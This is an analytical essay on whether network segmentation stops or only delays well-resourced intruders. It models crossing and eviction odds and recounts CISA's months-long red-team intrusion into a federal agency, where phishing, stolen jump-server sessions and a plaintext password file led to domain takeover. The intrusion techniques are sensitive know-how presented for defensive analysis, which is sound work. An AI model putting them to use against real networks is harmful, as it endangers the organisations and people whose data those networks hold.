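# Whether Network Segmentation Stops a Patient Intruder or Only Slows One

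## Compartments, lateral movement and the two views

Network segmentation divides an organisation's computer systems into separate parts, so that someone who breaks into one does not automatically gain access to the others. A hospital might run its patient monitors on one network and its payroll on another, with a device between them that blocks most traffic. A compartment is any set of systems, data or people that an organisation separates from the rest, and a segment is a compartment that network controls create.

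Nearly everyone in computer security agrees that segmentation helps. They disagree about whether it can stop a skilled, well-funded intruder with months to work, typically a foreign intelligence service, from reaching the most valuable material, or can only slow the intruder down.

### After the break-in

Professional hackers seldom describe their work in public, but in the conference talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), Rob Joyce explained which defences frustrate people like his own staff. He was then chief of Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit* (Ferran, 2016) reports that Joyce divided an intrusion into six stages: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, persistence, tool installation, lateral movement, and the collection and removal of data.

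The intruder studies the organisation and its staff, then gains a foothold on one machine, often through a malicious email attachment or a known, unpatched flaw. Persistence means arranging to keep that foothold. The intruder installs small tools first to prepare the way for larger ones. The first machine seldom holds what the intruder came for, so the intruder spreads to others inside the organisation, which is called lateral movement. A move from one compartment to another is called a crossing.

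Intruders often rely on stolen credentials at this stage, because an administrator's password lets them simply log in. In The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), Joyce's examples of everyday lapses include administrator credentials in scripts, networks with no segments, and logged suspicious activity that nobody followed up.

NSA's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) describes a 2013 theft from an American retail chain. Criminals obtained the login details of a heating and air-conditioning contractor, which had legitimate access to the retailer's corporate network because it monitored energy use and temperatures in several stores. They used the login to enter that network, reached the point-of-sale systems and took data on about 40 million payment cards. They needed no exotic technique to do this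 because the retailer had not properly separated the point-of-sale systems from the network the contractor used.

### What each kind of boundary checks

The oldest and most common boundary is the firewalled zone. A firewall sits at the edge of a large group of machines and checks each connection against a list of rules, mostly about which addresses may connect to which. It doesn't check who is using the machine. Once a connection is allowed in, little inside the zone checks it again. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) gives the example of a data centre whose servers all share one segment, so that any compromised machine in the organisation may be able to reach every one of them.

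Microsegmentation shrinks the zone to a single application or server, plus the few others it must communicate with to do its job. It also checks more about each request. In CISA's description, a policy enforcement point receives the request and passes details of the user, device and connection to a policy decision point. The decision point applies the organisation's rules and can consult other records, such as the device's health or current threat reports. The enforcement point then allows or blocks access, and the system checks periodically during the session that access is still justified. An employee may be allowed in on a known laptop during office hours but refused after hours on an unknown device abroad. The obvious weakness is that an intruder working from the employee's own laptop during office hours presents all the right attributes.

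Firewalls and gates usually rely on a directory to confirm that an account is genuine. In many companies a single directory authenticates everyone, and whoever controls it can enter every compartment that trusts it. A separate identity domain removes that dependence by giving the sensitive compartment its own directory and accepting only accounts from it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the annual review by Google's incident-response firm, recommends this for backup systems and for hypervisors (the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical server) because a shared identity provider is a single point of failure.

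A jump server is a hardened machine that administrators must go through to reach a sensitive compartment, which refuses administrative connections from anywhere else. The server requires them to log in, usually with a second proof of identity, and gives defenders one place to watch. An intruder who takes over the jump server, or an administrator's live session on it, can use the same route into the compartment.

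An air gap means a system has no network connection to the outside. No traffic arrives to be checked, so the gap's strength depends on what people carry across it. The Register reported that Joyce named removable media as a useful way into such systems and pointed to Stuxnet, the malware that reached Iran's nuclear programme.

Every boundary here except the air gap depends on a control plane, meaning the shared systems (directories, identity services, virtual-machine managers and routers) that administer the others. NSA warns that a central controller managing all the segments can become a priority target. Mandiant reports intruders who went to the storage beneath the virtual machines, copied whole virtual disks and extracted the directory's database without logging in to the machine that held it. An intruder with that access doesn't have to pass the checks at any boundary.

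### Assume breach

Older practice put most of the effort into defending the network perimeter. The current doctrine, zero trust, assumes that the perimeter has failed. NSA (2021) described the model as assuming that a breach "is inevitable or has already occurred". Under the agency's fuller definition, reproduced in Infoblox's *The National Security Agency Releases Guidance on Zero Trust Security*, defenders should operate as though an adversary "already has a presence within the environment" and deny every request by default. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) restates the premise that traffic, users, devices and infrastructure may all be compromised.

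If we assume the intruder is already inside, a defence has to be judged by what happens after entry, which depends mostly on internal boundaries. The same assumption means the control plane may also be compromised, which is a problem for any boundary that relies on it.

### Two views, and three meanings of "stops"

The first view is that segmentation limits an intruder's theft to what one compartment holds, instead of leaving them a foothold from which to keep collecting new material over time. On this view, the organisation should expect to lose a compartment now and then, and should arrange things so that it can withstand the loss.

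The second view holds that a well-resourced intruder with months inside the network will cross the boundaries anyway, by finding a forgotten connection or waiting for an administrator with the right access to log in. On this view, segmentation delays the loss without much reducing it.

The two views hardly differ about a criminal who picks the easiest of a thousand victims: both predict that a well-segmented network will send many such people elsewhere. They part over the intruder who wants this organisation in particular. Part of the argument there comes from the word "stops", which can carry any of three claims:

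1. The intruder never crosses the boundary.
2. The intruder could cross it, but only at a cost they will not pay.
3. Defenders detect the attempt and evict the intruder before the crossing succeeds.

The first claim is the strongest and the easiest to refute, since one confirmed crossing disproves it for that design. The second depends on the intruder as much as on the boundary. Crossing takes time and rare tools and risks exposure, and an intelligence service with a named target will accept more of all three than a gang will. The third requires only that the boundary hold for longer than the defenders take to notice and respond, so the value of any delay depends on how quickly they act. Eviction here means removing the intruder and every means they have of returning, so closing one account while a second foothold survives does not count.

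Someone who holds the second view rejects the first claim for patient intruders and doubts the second claim, but can still accept the third where monitoring is good. The two camps are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Their remaining disagreement is largely empirical and concerns how often defenders notice an intruder in time.

### What the agencies promise

Official guidance mostly describes segmentation as limiting intruders rather than stopping them. In its 2024 sheet, NSA writes that network controls "curtail" lateral movement, "inhibit" it, "limit" the impact of a compromise, and help an organisation "contain, detect, and isolate" intrusions. NSA also makes some stronger claims, saying that boundaries shrink the attack surface "to prevent lateral movement" and that separating large zones could have prevented the 2013 retail theft. Of the finer microsegments around individual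 tills, it says only that they "might have limited the impact".

CISA uses similar language. It says microsegmentation works by "reducing the attack surface, limiting lateral movement and increasing visibility", and that the design as a whole must "minimize the damage" of breaches, which it presumes will occur. CISA also tells organisations to work out how an adversary could bypass each boundary, so that they can monitor whatever they cannot fully block. The 2022 White House memorandum that CISA cites as its mandate requires that an intruder "cannot easily move laterally", which allows that an intruder could still do so with effort. Outside government, Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026) says microsegmentation "aids with" preventing lateral movement.

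Of the three claims, this language supports the third, along with the idea of a bounded loss, and barely addresses the second. NSA's sheet does not estimate how much time or money an intruder must spend to cross a boundary. At the most advanced level of its maturity scale, it tells owners to test which paths would still let an intruder move between segments, which implies that NSA expects some to exist. The agencies' careful verbs are weak evidence about how well boundaries perform. An agency would choose them even if the controls worked very well, because it would not want to guarantee a network that was later breached. The verbs do show how far the agencies are willing to vouch for the controls.

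### An attacker's testimony

Joyce's talk supports the first view more than one might expect from the head of a hacking unit. According to Ferran, he said that intruders rarely land where they need to be, and that nothing frustrates his people more than being inside a network and knowing where the target is, but having no path to it. He said that "well-run networks really do make our job hard", and recommended segmenting networks, restricting data to those who need it, and having an administrator who pays attention to anomalies.

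He also said that on large corporate networks "persistence and focus will get you in" without any secret flaw. That remark is about getting into the organisation in the first place, so it supports the second view less than it seems to. His evidence on movement between compartments is the frustration he described, and he gave no figures for how often a missing path ended an operation or how long it delayed one.

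The security writer Bruce Schneier asked in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* why the agency had let Joyce, its chief hacker, speak at all. eWeek's *NSA Gives Advice on Defending Against Nation State Attackers* quotes his answer, that the NSA is, or believes it is, so sophisticated that such defences "won't slow it down significantly". This is an untested inference about the agency's confidence. Joyce's own experience is a stronger reason for caution. The Register reports his account of NSA testers who told a network's owners about flaws, returned two years later and found the same flaws still open, so the well-run network that frustrates him may be rare.

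### How long intruders stay

The third claim describes a race between intruders and defenders, and the closest public measure of the defenders' speed is dwell time, the interval from an intruder's entry to their detection. In Mandiant's 2025 figures, which come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations, the median dwell time across all cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and also for North Korean IT workers, operatives who take remote jobs inside the companies they target. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, had an average dwell time of 393 days.

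Ransomware gangs keep a different schedule from spies. The report's executive edition gives no separate median dwell time for ransomware, but it records that the attackers told the victim themselves in 44% of cases, as a gang must if it wants to be paid. Such a gang chooses when its dwell time ends. It also starts fast. One group often obtains the foothold and another exploits it, and the median time between the two fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A boundary that delays a gang by a few days could therefore help a lot. Delaying a spy by three weeks, out of a median stay of four months, achieves nothing unless something prompts the defenders to look during that time.

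These numbers cover only intruders who were eventually found, and only in Mandiant's cases, so the espionage figure is probably too low. Dwell time also includes long quiet periods and doesn't show when, or whether, the intruder crossed from one network segment to another. Often nobody can reconstruct that afterwards. Mandiant notes that organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so by the time anyone investigates a 393-day intrusion, the record of roughly the first 300 days is gone.

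### Why the answer matters to an AI developer

AI developers belong to the sector that intruders hit most often. High-tech companies made up 17% of the targets in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, ahead of finance at 14.6%, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). AI developers hold two kinds of secrets, and the consequences of theft are very different for each. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, usually stored in a very large file. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how for building such models, and many fit on a page.

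A single theft of either kind loses value over time. Stolen weights, for example, become less valuable as the developer trains newer models. Standing access does not lose value in the same way, because the intruder can also read next month's results. Suppose a laboratory settles one important design question a week. An intruder who could see all that work and stayed for 122 days, the median dwell time for espionage, would collect about seventeen answers and would probably also learn which approaches had failed.

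Model weights and research insights therefore need different things from a boundary. Evicting an intruder a week after the weights are copied does not undo the loss, so only a boundary that holds, or an alarm that sounds before the copying finishes, is of much use. Insights leak continuously, so even a late eviction protects whatever the laboratory has yet to discover. Compartments between research projects, like those the research institute RAND has proposed for AI developers, also limit how much an intruder can see from any one foothold.

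## How much a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how quickly the defenders act, so estimating it means comparing two lengths of time.

### Protection measured in time

The security author Winn Schwartau expressed the value of a delay as a formula in the 1990s. A system is secure if P > D + R, where P is how long a protection holds, D is how long defenders take to detect the attack, and R is how long they take to react. Banks likewise judge a vault by how long its door resists a torch of a given temperature. Schwartau recalls in Times Higher Education that he worked out the formula with a companion, and Cutter's *It's About Time* (2001) traces it to his 1999 book *Time Based Security*.

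Schwartau's main example is a jewellery shop. One hammer blow breaks its plate-glass window, so the window gives no protection and P is zero. The alarm takes one second to detect the break-in, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes to arrive. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and its owner can ask how much a thief could carry off in that time.

He applies the same reasoning to computer networks as to the shop window. Nobody can measure how long a firewall will hold, so he sets protection time (P) to zero and adds detection time (D) to response time (R). In his worked case the alarm takes 10 seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a keyboard takes five, and the repair takes two, which adds up to nine minutes and ten seconds. He admits that he allows five minutes for reaching the keyboard so as not to embarrass his audiences, and that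 notification alone can take 64 hours. When the intruders are spies, detection alone takes months, and response time hardly matters.

Setting P to zero is too harsh, because it assumes that every internal boundary is worthless. But the reason for doing so still holds, since no vendor sells a network boundary rated by how many hours it will delay an intruder.

The formula also leaves out where the monitoring is. If three boundaries each delay an intruder by 60 days and only the innermost is monitored, P appears to be 180 days, but the intruder is unobserved for the first 120, so defenders can react only during the last 60.

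Another weakness is that P, D and R are single numbers, while real intrusions vary a great deal. An intruder who usually needs two months may find an administrator's password in the first week.

### Crossing against eviction

A simple model allows for luck by treating crossings and evictions as random events. Suppose an intruder gets through a boundary at a constant average rate of a per day, and the defenders find and fully evict the intruder at a constant average rate of b per day. The chance of passing one boundary before eviction is then a/(a+b). Because the rates are constant, the time already spent in the network doesn't change the odds at the next boundary, so the chance of passing k boundaries in a row before eviction is (a/(a+b))^k.

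If an intruder takes an average of C days to cross a boundary and defenders take an average of E days to evict them, the intruder's chance of crossing each boundary before being evicted is E/(E+C).

This example assumes three boundaries and a mean time of 60 days to cross each one. The 60 is a round number for a careful, competent intruder, not a measurement. If nobody is looking, b is zero and the intruder always gets through eventually, so segmentation only postpones the loss, as the second view holds. The chance that the intruder is through all three boundaries is 19% after 90 days and 94% after a year. Three more boundaries would lower the one-year figure to 57%, but the chance of being through all six after two years would be 98%.

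Delay can still be worth paying for. If a secret matters for only 90 days, three unmonitored boundaries will protect it about four times in five, but they do little to protect a secret that stays valuable for years.

If defenders take 180 days on average to detect and evict the intruder, the intruder has a 75% chance of crossing each boundary and a 42% chance of crossing all three. If they take 20 days, the chances fall to 25% and 1.6%.

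| Mean time to eviction | Passes one boundary | Passes three | Passes six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 25% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 60 days | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 180 days | 75% | 42% | 18% |
| 393 days | 87% | 65% | 43% |

Evicting an intruder in 20 days instead of 180 cuts the chance that they cross three boundaries by a factor of 27. Doubling the number of boundaries to six cuts the chance that they cross them all by a factor of 64 if the defender evicts in 20 days, but only about 2.4 if eviction takes 180. Extra compartments are therefore worth most to organisations that already catch intruders quickly. An organisation that takes six months to evict would do better to improve its monitoring first.

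The two eviction times happen to be close to observed ones. If dwell times followed the model's distribution, Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage cases would imply a mean of about 176 days, and its median of 14 days for all cases would imply a mean of about 20. The 393 days in the last row is the average for BRICKSTORM intrusions. But eviction comes later than detection, and Mandiant's figures leave out undiscovered intruders, so the 42% for a 60-day crossing time is probably too favorable to the defender.

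The intruder's crossing time matters as much as the defender's eviction time, because the formula depends only on their ratio. An intruder who crosses in 6 days instead of 60 has a 46% chance of succeeding against the defender who evicts in 20.

In the model, the rare intruders who get through all three boundaries against the 20-day defender take 45 days on average, or 15 per boundary, although the underlying crossing time is 60 days per boundary. The defender has already removed the slower intruders. Anyone who estimates crossing times only from published cases of successful intrusions into well-defended networks will therefore underestimate how long the boundaries delay a typical intruder.

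### Where the multiplication breaks down

The 1.6% is the best case for segmentation in these examples, and it depends on several assumptions that a patient intruder can break.

One assumption is that the intruder tries only once. An intelligence service that loses its foothold can send another phishing email. If each attempt has an independent 1.6% chance of success, a dozen attempts have about a 17% chance that at least one succeeds. At roughly 20 days each, the dozen would take about eight months, plus the time needed to get back in. Reaching an even chance of at least one success would take 44 attempts. But each eviction shows the defenders some of the intruder's tools and routes, and a service that has been caught ten times may decide that the target is not worth an eleventh try. Segmentation would then have stopped the intruder in the second sense, by deterring it.

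The formula also assumes that boundaries fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single fault defeats several safeguards at once, as when a flood disables a main generator and its backup because both are in the same basement. The most likely common cause in a segmented network is the control plane, for example a directory that all three compartments trust.

Suppose that in each attempt the intruder has a 10% chance of taking over the shared control plane before being evicted, and that this opens every boundary. The chance of success rises from 1.6% to about 11%, which is the 10% plus 1.6% of the remaining 90%. Three more boundaries would lower it only to about 10%, because they don't protect the control plane. Halving the control-plane risk would lower it to 6.5%. The 10% is invented, but for any figure well above 1.6%, adding boundaries behind the same control plane adds almost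 no protection.

Repeated attempts make this worse, by an amount that depends on what the 10% represents. If it is the chance that the network contains a particular flaw that any attempt would find, the probability that at least one of a dozen attempts succeeds is about 25%. If each attempt instead has its own 10% chance, for example because success depends on whether an administrator logs in to the wrong machine that month, the probability is about 77%.

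Uncertainty about the intruder has a similar effect, even without a shared system. Suppose half of all intruders need 20 days per boundary and the other half need 100. The average is still 60 days, but the chance of passing three boundaries before a 20-day eviction is now 6.5%, four times the earlier figure. Nearly all of that chance comes from the fast half. An intruder who passes the first boundary is probably a fast one, and so is more likely to pass the second.

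Intruders also learn as they go. The first crossing may yield network diagrams, passwords and a sense of how the administrators work. If each crossing halves the time needed for the next, from 60 days to 30 and then 15, the intruder's chance of success against the 20-day defender rises from 1.6% to 5.7%. An evicted intruder keeps much of this knowledge, and one who returns and needs only 20 days per boundary has a 12.5% chance on each new attempt.

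Defenders can also gain from depth. An inner compartment with forty machines and predictable traffic is easier to watch than an office network with thousands of laptops. If the mean time to eviction halves at each step inward, from 20 days to 10 and then 5, and the intruder learns nothing, their chance of crossing all three boundaries falls to about 0.3%. With the same three boundaries, that chance can range from 0.3% to more than 10%, depending on whether the intruder or the defender learns faster and whether the compartments share a control plane.

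### Resets that need no alarm

Defenders can also evict intruders they haven't noticed, by changing every password or rebuilding every server on a schedule. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses this as a game. Three of its four authors worked at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company, and the fourth was the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest.

A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either can take control at any time by moving. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who held the resource only by moving again. Each player's score is the fraction of time in control minus the average cost of their moves.

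In the simplest version, both sides move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the defender resets every 30 days and the attacker breaks back in every 60. The attacker breaks in during half of the 30-day intervals and holds the resource for an average of 15 days in each of those, so they control it 25% of the time. If the defender resets only every 90 days and the attacker breaks back in every 30, the attacker controls it 83% of the time.

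Frequent resets can also make the attacker give up. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as 40 days of control is worth. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule will hold the resource for at most half of each interval on average, so if resets come more often than every 80 days, attacking costs more than it brings in. An attacker who learns the schedule can strike just after a reset and keep the resource for nearly the whole interval. According to *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, in which Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues turned the game into practical advice, resets have to come more often than every 40 days to deter that attacker.

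A fixed reset schedule is therefore risky when the attacker can observe it, as they often can. Someone with a stolen password can find out that it has changed by trying to log in, but the defender who changes it doesn't learn whether it was stolen. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can remove this advantage by resetting at random intervals, with the same chance of a reset at every moment. The attacker then can't use the time of the last reset to predict the next, and can do no better than strike at regular intervals. Bowers and colleagues use this result to argue against the common rule that passwords must change every 90 days.

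They also recommend lowering the defender's costs and raising the attacker's. Restoring a virtual machine from a clean image takes a couple of minutes, so its owner can do it often. Splitting a secret across several servers, so that a thief needs every piece, multiplies the attacker's cost by the number of servers. They calculate the defender's score on a scale where 1 would mean permanent control at no cost. A defender who resets at random times, against an attacker who learns when the last reset happened, scores about 0.13 when both sides' moves cost the same and 0.75 when the attacker's cost four times as much.

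Random resets raise b in the crossing model without relying on detection. Rebuilding everything at random intervals averaging 30 days would give an intruder facing three boundaries a 3.7% chance of crossing them all, even if nobody ever noticed an attack. Adding monitoring that evicts the intruder after 180 days on average lowers the chance to 2.7%, because the two rates add. Most of the combined protection comes from the resets.

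A reset must remove every foothold at once. For a whole organisation, van Dijk and colleagues treat a defender's move as something like patching all machines, refreshing all passwords and reinstalling all critical servers. Few organisations could do that monthly. A partial reset may achieve nothing, and they note that patching a machine will not dislodge an intruder who got in through a flaw the patch doesn't cover.

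The game also covers only attackers who want persistent control, not a one-time mission. It therefore fits ongoing access to a laboratory's research better than the theft of model weights, which can succeed even if the intruder has control only 25% of the time.

FlipIt does not model compartments. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), an extension of the game to insiders, describes the resource as a whole that neither player can partly control. Laszka, Horvath and colleagues extended the game to several resources in *FlipThem*, with one version in which the attacker needs all of them at once and another in which any one is enough. When the attacker needs all of them, and both sides move at random on each resource separately, the attacker's share of time in control is a product of terms of the form a/(a+b), where b is now the defender's reset rate. This is the crossing formula again, but here it gives a share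 of time rather than the chance of one successful run.

In Laszka and colleagues' game, when attacker and defender move at equal rates, an attacker who takes three resources independently controls all of them 12.5% of the time, and one who always takes all three together controls them 25% of the time. With six resources, the figures are 1.6% and 14%. The independent attacker's share falls exponentially as resources are added, while the synchronised attacker's falls only as a power law. The synchronised attacker in the game must still spend effort on each resource separately, whereas a control-plane compromise might open all six for the effort of taking one.

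### What segmentation scores measure

All of these calculations need a crossing time, but the published measures of segmentation don't include one. They mostly show which machines can connect to which.

*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) studies two real networks, a university's with 300 machines and a life-care organisation's with 238. It compares the microsegmented form of each network with a hypothetical flat version in which every machine could reach every other, and reports that microsegmentation improved exposure and robustness by 60% to 90%. One of the paper's four authors works for ditno, which sells microsegmentation.

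Segmentation greatly reduced the number of permitted direct connections, which fell from 90,000 to 4,045 at the university. The study's broader exposure measure, which also counts the services available on each connection, fell by more than 99% in both networks. That drop is partly due to the assumption that any machine on the flat network might be listening on all 65,535 possible ports.

An intruder without a direct connection to a machine can still reach it through another one. Counting indirect routes, segmentation cut off only 5.6% of the university's machine pairs and 27.3% of the other network's. Among the university pairs that could still reach each other, the average chain of permitted connections was 2.14 steps long, compared with one step on a flat network. Basta and colleagues attribute the university's poor result to its larger number of management services. The directory, backup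 and name-lookup servers stayed connected to a great many machines after segmentation, so the conditions for a common-cause failure were present in an ordinary network.

They also built an attack graph for the university, which maps the sequences of steps an intruder could take to gain privileges by exploiting known flaws. The number of shortest attack paths fell from 1,633,440 to 3,455, and their average length rose from 5 steps to 10. The shortest of these paths still took 2 steps, and 265 of the original 359 paths of that length remained. The estimated probability of compromise, which also reflects how severe the flaws are, fell by about 20% on average, and for one machine it fell from 0.8 to 0.64.

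Segmentation's effect on a patient intruder depends on the path the intruder takes. Suppose, very roughly, that each step is a race the intruder wins 75% of the time. Segmentation then cuts the chance of success on the average path from 24% to 6%, but leaves it at 56% on the shortest path. According to the study, an attacker would need to know the flaws across the whole system to choose the shortest path deliberately. A hurried criminal won't have that knowledge, but a patient intruder could gain it through months of quiet exploration. The study therefore supports the first view for an intruder who takes whatever route turns up, and the second for one who has time to look for the best.

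*How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) proposes a simpler measure called "segmentedness", the fraction of all pairs of machines that the organisation's policy blocks from communicating directly. It runs from 0 for a completely open network to 1 when no machines can connect. An organisation can estimate it by testing randomly chosen pairs, and 97 pairs are enough to get within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. The test takes little enough effort to repeat every quarter, so it is good for spotting a network that is slowly becoming more open.

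The share of machine pairs that policy blocks from connecting is a poor guide to how far an intruder could go. The university that Basta and colleagues studied would score about 0.95, although nearly all of its machines could still reach one another indirectly. A more extreme example is a network of 1,000 machines in which 999 may connect only to one central server. Policy permits 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs, so the score is 0.998, but an intruder who takes over the server can connect directly to every other machine.

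Dube acknowledges that the score leaves out multi-step movement, attacker behaviour, chokepoints and whether the controls actually enforce the policy. But elsewhere in the paper he calls it "a direct proxy for the difficulty of unauthorized lateral movement", which is too strong given those omissions. Even if all 97 tested pairs are blocked, up to 1.5% of all pairs could still be open by his calculation. In a network of 10,000 machines, that is up to about 750,000 connections, and an intruder may need only a few of them.

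Other researchers have come closer to measuring an attack. One metric that Dube reviews estimates the chance that an intruder on one machine can reach another within a set number of steps, weighting each step by how easy the connection is to abuse. In another study, researchers simulated an attack on a flat network and a segmented one, and lateral movement was less successful where firewalls separated the zones. Dube objects that the metric depends on a model of the attacker and that the study treats segmentation as either present or absent.

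Basta and colleagues found only one earlier study that timed an attacker's passage through a microsegmented network. They criticised it for using a simulated network and for measuring the attacker's skill instead of the strength of the controls. The objection to simulation is fair, but a separate measure of the controls' strength may not exist, because the time to cross a boundary depends on both the intruder and the boundary. A firewall rule that holds a novice for a year might hold an intelligence service for an afternoon if the service already has a working password for the other side. A map of permitted connections doesn't show how long eviction will take either, because that depends on who is watching and how quickly they act. Both times have to be measured by watching capable people try, as in a red-team test that records when the testers crossed each boundary and when the defenders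 first noticed.

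## A months-long undetected red-team test at a US federal agency

In 2023 CISA tested the defences of a large, unnamed US federal civilian agency with a red team, a group authorised to attack an organisation as a real adversary would. The team spent months inside the network. CISA's advisory AA24-193A, published in July 2024, describes the network boundaries the team met, what stopped it or let it through, and what the agency's staff noticed.

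### The design

CISA calls this type of assessment SILENTSHIELD. A red team first spends a long period imitating a foreign state's hackers, without warning the defenders. CISA has legal authority to look for weaknesses in federal civilian systems with or without an agency's permission. The team had contacts at the agency, whom CISA calls trusted agents, but it did not notify the security operations centre, which watches for intrusions, until June.

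The team set out to take over the agency's Windows domain, a group of accounts and machines managed through one directory, and to find routes from there into other networks. After reaching those goals, the team switched to a wider range of tools, many typical of less skilled attackers, to attract the defenders' attention. It left the system logs intact so that the agency could reconstruct the break-in.

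The timeline in CISA (2024) gives these dates:

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days since first entry |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Team enters the Solaris enclave | 0 |
| 23 February | Team sends phishing email to Windows users | 29 |
| 24 February | Team controls the whole Solaris enclave | 30 |
| 10 March | Team enters the Windows network | 44 |
| 30 March | Team controls the Windows domain | 64 |
| 24 April | Team controls the parent domain | 89 |
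| 12 June | Team notifies the security operations centre | 138 |
| 10 August | Interactive collaboration begins | 197 |

CISA says the whole assessment lasted about eight months, including three spent working with the defenders. The timeline lists 198 days for the simulated attack and 101 for the collaboration, a total of nearly ten months. The totals probably differ because the phases overlapped, with the collaboration counted from the notification in June.

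### The Solaris enclave

The team first got in through a public web server that the agency had left unpatched against a known flaw for three months. The server led to a compartment, or enclave, of machines running the Solaris operating system. The team told its contacts about the unpatched server the next day, but the agency took more than two weeks to patch it. By then the team had other ways to stay inside.

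The servers in the enclave did not depend on a shared directory, which should have prevented a single compromise from exposing them all. But most of them had the same local accounts with the same permissions. The team found a scrambled copy of a privileged account's password in an old backup file that anyone on the machine could read. The password was weak enough to recover quickly, and because many machines used it, it gave the team access to much of the enclave, much as capturing a central directory would have. Some of these machines were high-value servers with no internet access, which the team reached through neighbouring machines.

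A few servers refused the account because someone had changed its password on them. To get into these, the team captured the password of a second account, used by a security scanner that logged in to every server to look for flaws. This gave the team unrestricted control of the enclave 30 days after it first got in. The agency had in effect made the scanner part of the enclave's control plane, because a tool that can log in everywhere with high privileges is as useful to an intruder as a directory.

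From the enclave, the team had months of access to sensitive databases and web applications, and it collected personal information. But it could not get into the Windows network because it had no credentials that worked there.

### Entry from the other side

The team also tried phishing, without waiting for the Solaris route to open. It gathered employees' names from public sources, worked out their email addresses and chose people who regularly dealt with the public. It sent the email on 23 February, a day before it finished taking over the enclave. One recipient fell for it, and by 10 March the team had a workstation inside the Windows network.

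After obtaining Windows credentials, the team showed that it could now move undetected between the two networks, which it had failed to do earlier. It went through the agency's Windows jump servers. The network already allowed this connection, but the team had lacked a valid login. CISA lists insufficient segmentation among its findings and says this let the team move "into, within, and out of" both environments. While working with the team, the owners of the Solaris network also discovered that several of their firewalls had been accidentally switched off or misconfigured. A segmentation score calculated from the agency's written policy would have missed these faults.

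The test gives only a lower limit on how long the boundary would have held. After 44 days in the enclave, the team entered the Windows network by another route and no longer needed a way across. CISA thinks an adversary could probably have got through with prolonged password guessing or with credentials leaked elsewhere, since the team later found several Windows service accounts with weak passwords. That is plausible, but CISA made this judgement after the team had seen those accounts from the inside, and nobody measured how long an intruder without that knowledge would have needed.

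### From one workstation to the domain

Once inside the Windows network, the team met few network boundaries. CISA found that internal servers could reach almost any other machine in the domain, whatever its purpose or location. The main obstacle was the identity-management system, which controlled how people used credentials. CISA says the system hampered the team by blocking two common techniques for reusing stolen login material without knowing the password.

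The system covered only accounts the agency had enrolled in it. On an open file share, the team found a password file left by a former employee, with the names and passwords of several privileged service accounts in plain text. One of these accounts had administrator rights over the parent domain, and another could administer most of the servers in the agency's own domain. Neither was enrolled, and nobody had changed either password in more than eight years. The team also took over the sessions of users who had already logged in, and the system accepted those sessions as valid.

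The agency's jump servers came closest to being a proper internal barrier. Workstation administrators and server administrators used separate ones, so taking over a workstation administrator's machine did not expose server administrators. But server administrators and domain administrators occasionally shared a jump server. The team took over one that server administrators used, waited until a domain administrator logged in, and stole that person's session. With it, the team reached a domain controller, a machine that runs the directory, and copied the credentials for the entire domain 20 days after entering the Windows network.

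A boundary that administrators occasionally breach is much weaker against a patient intruder than it looks. If a domain administrator logs in to the shared machine once a month on average, at random times, an intruder who can watch it for 20 days has a 49% chance of catching a login. The chance rises to 99% over 138 days, the time that passed before the team notified the operations centre. CISA doesn't report how often the sharing happened, but over a long stay, weekly and monthly logins would give an intruder nearly the same chance.

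Full separation of the jump servers, which CISA recommends, would have closed this route. It might not have protected the agency, because the former employee's file already contained an account with administrator rights over the parent domain. The team took control of that domain on 24 April.

CISA also found that the team could now reach the agency's most sensitive servers, including "tier zero" assets, which control identity and access for all other systems. None of the servers it reached had any noticeable extra protection or restriction on network access. CISA says the agency should have accepted administrative connections to them only from designated accounts on specific machines or enclaves. That would block some intruders and reduce the ordinary traffic around these servers, so an unusual connection would stand out. An intruder with control of the domain might still have found a way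 to a designated machine, but that would have required an extra step where defenders could see it.

### Into other agencies

The agency's domain had trust links with the domains of other federal organisations, meaning each side accepted accounts the other had authenticated. The team used one of these links to obtain an account at a partner organisation, again because of a weak password, but the account had too few privileges for the team to move to any machine there. The partner had a trust link with a second organisation, where the team recovered the password of a highly privileged service account and used it to take over a machine.

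As at the Solaris enclave, a restriction held where the team first met it, and the team went elsewhere. CISA says that routine audits and assessments rarely examine routes between organisations, because of legal agreements and because different bodies own the networks. The second partner could have separated its own network carefully and still have been exposed through an organisation two links away.

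While experimenting with these routes, the team was administering some of the network boundaries itself. It changed the firewall rules on the agency's domain controller and later removed the changes, and the agency's monitoring detected neither action.

### Did the enclave boundary work?

Segmentation kept the team, which had complete control of the enclave, from using it to get into the Windows network. If the phishing had failed, the breach might have stayed inside the enclave for some time. In a flat network with shared accounts, the scanner's password could have given the team access to everything in February.

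The boundary did little to protect the agency as a whole. The loss it contained was still serious, because the enclave held high-value servers and personal information and the team kept access to it for months. The Windows network could also be entered separately from the internet, through staff email.

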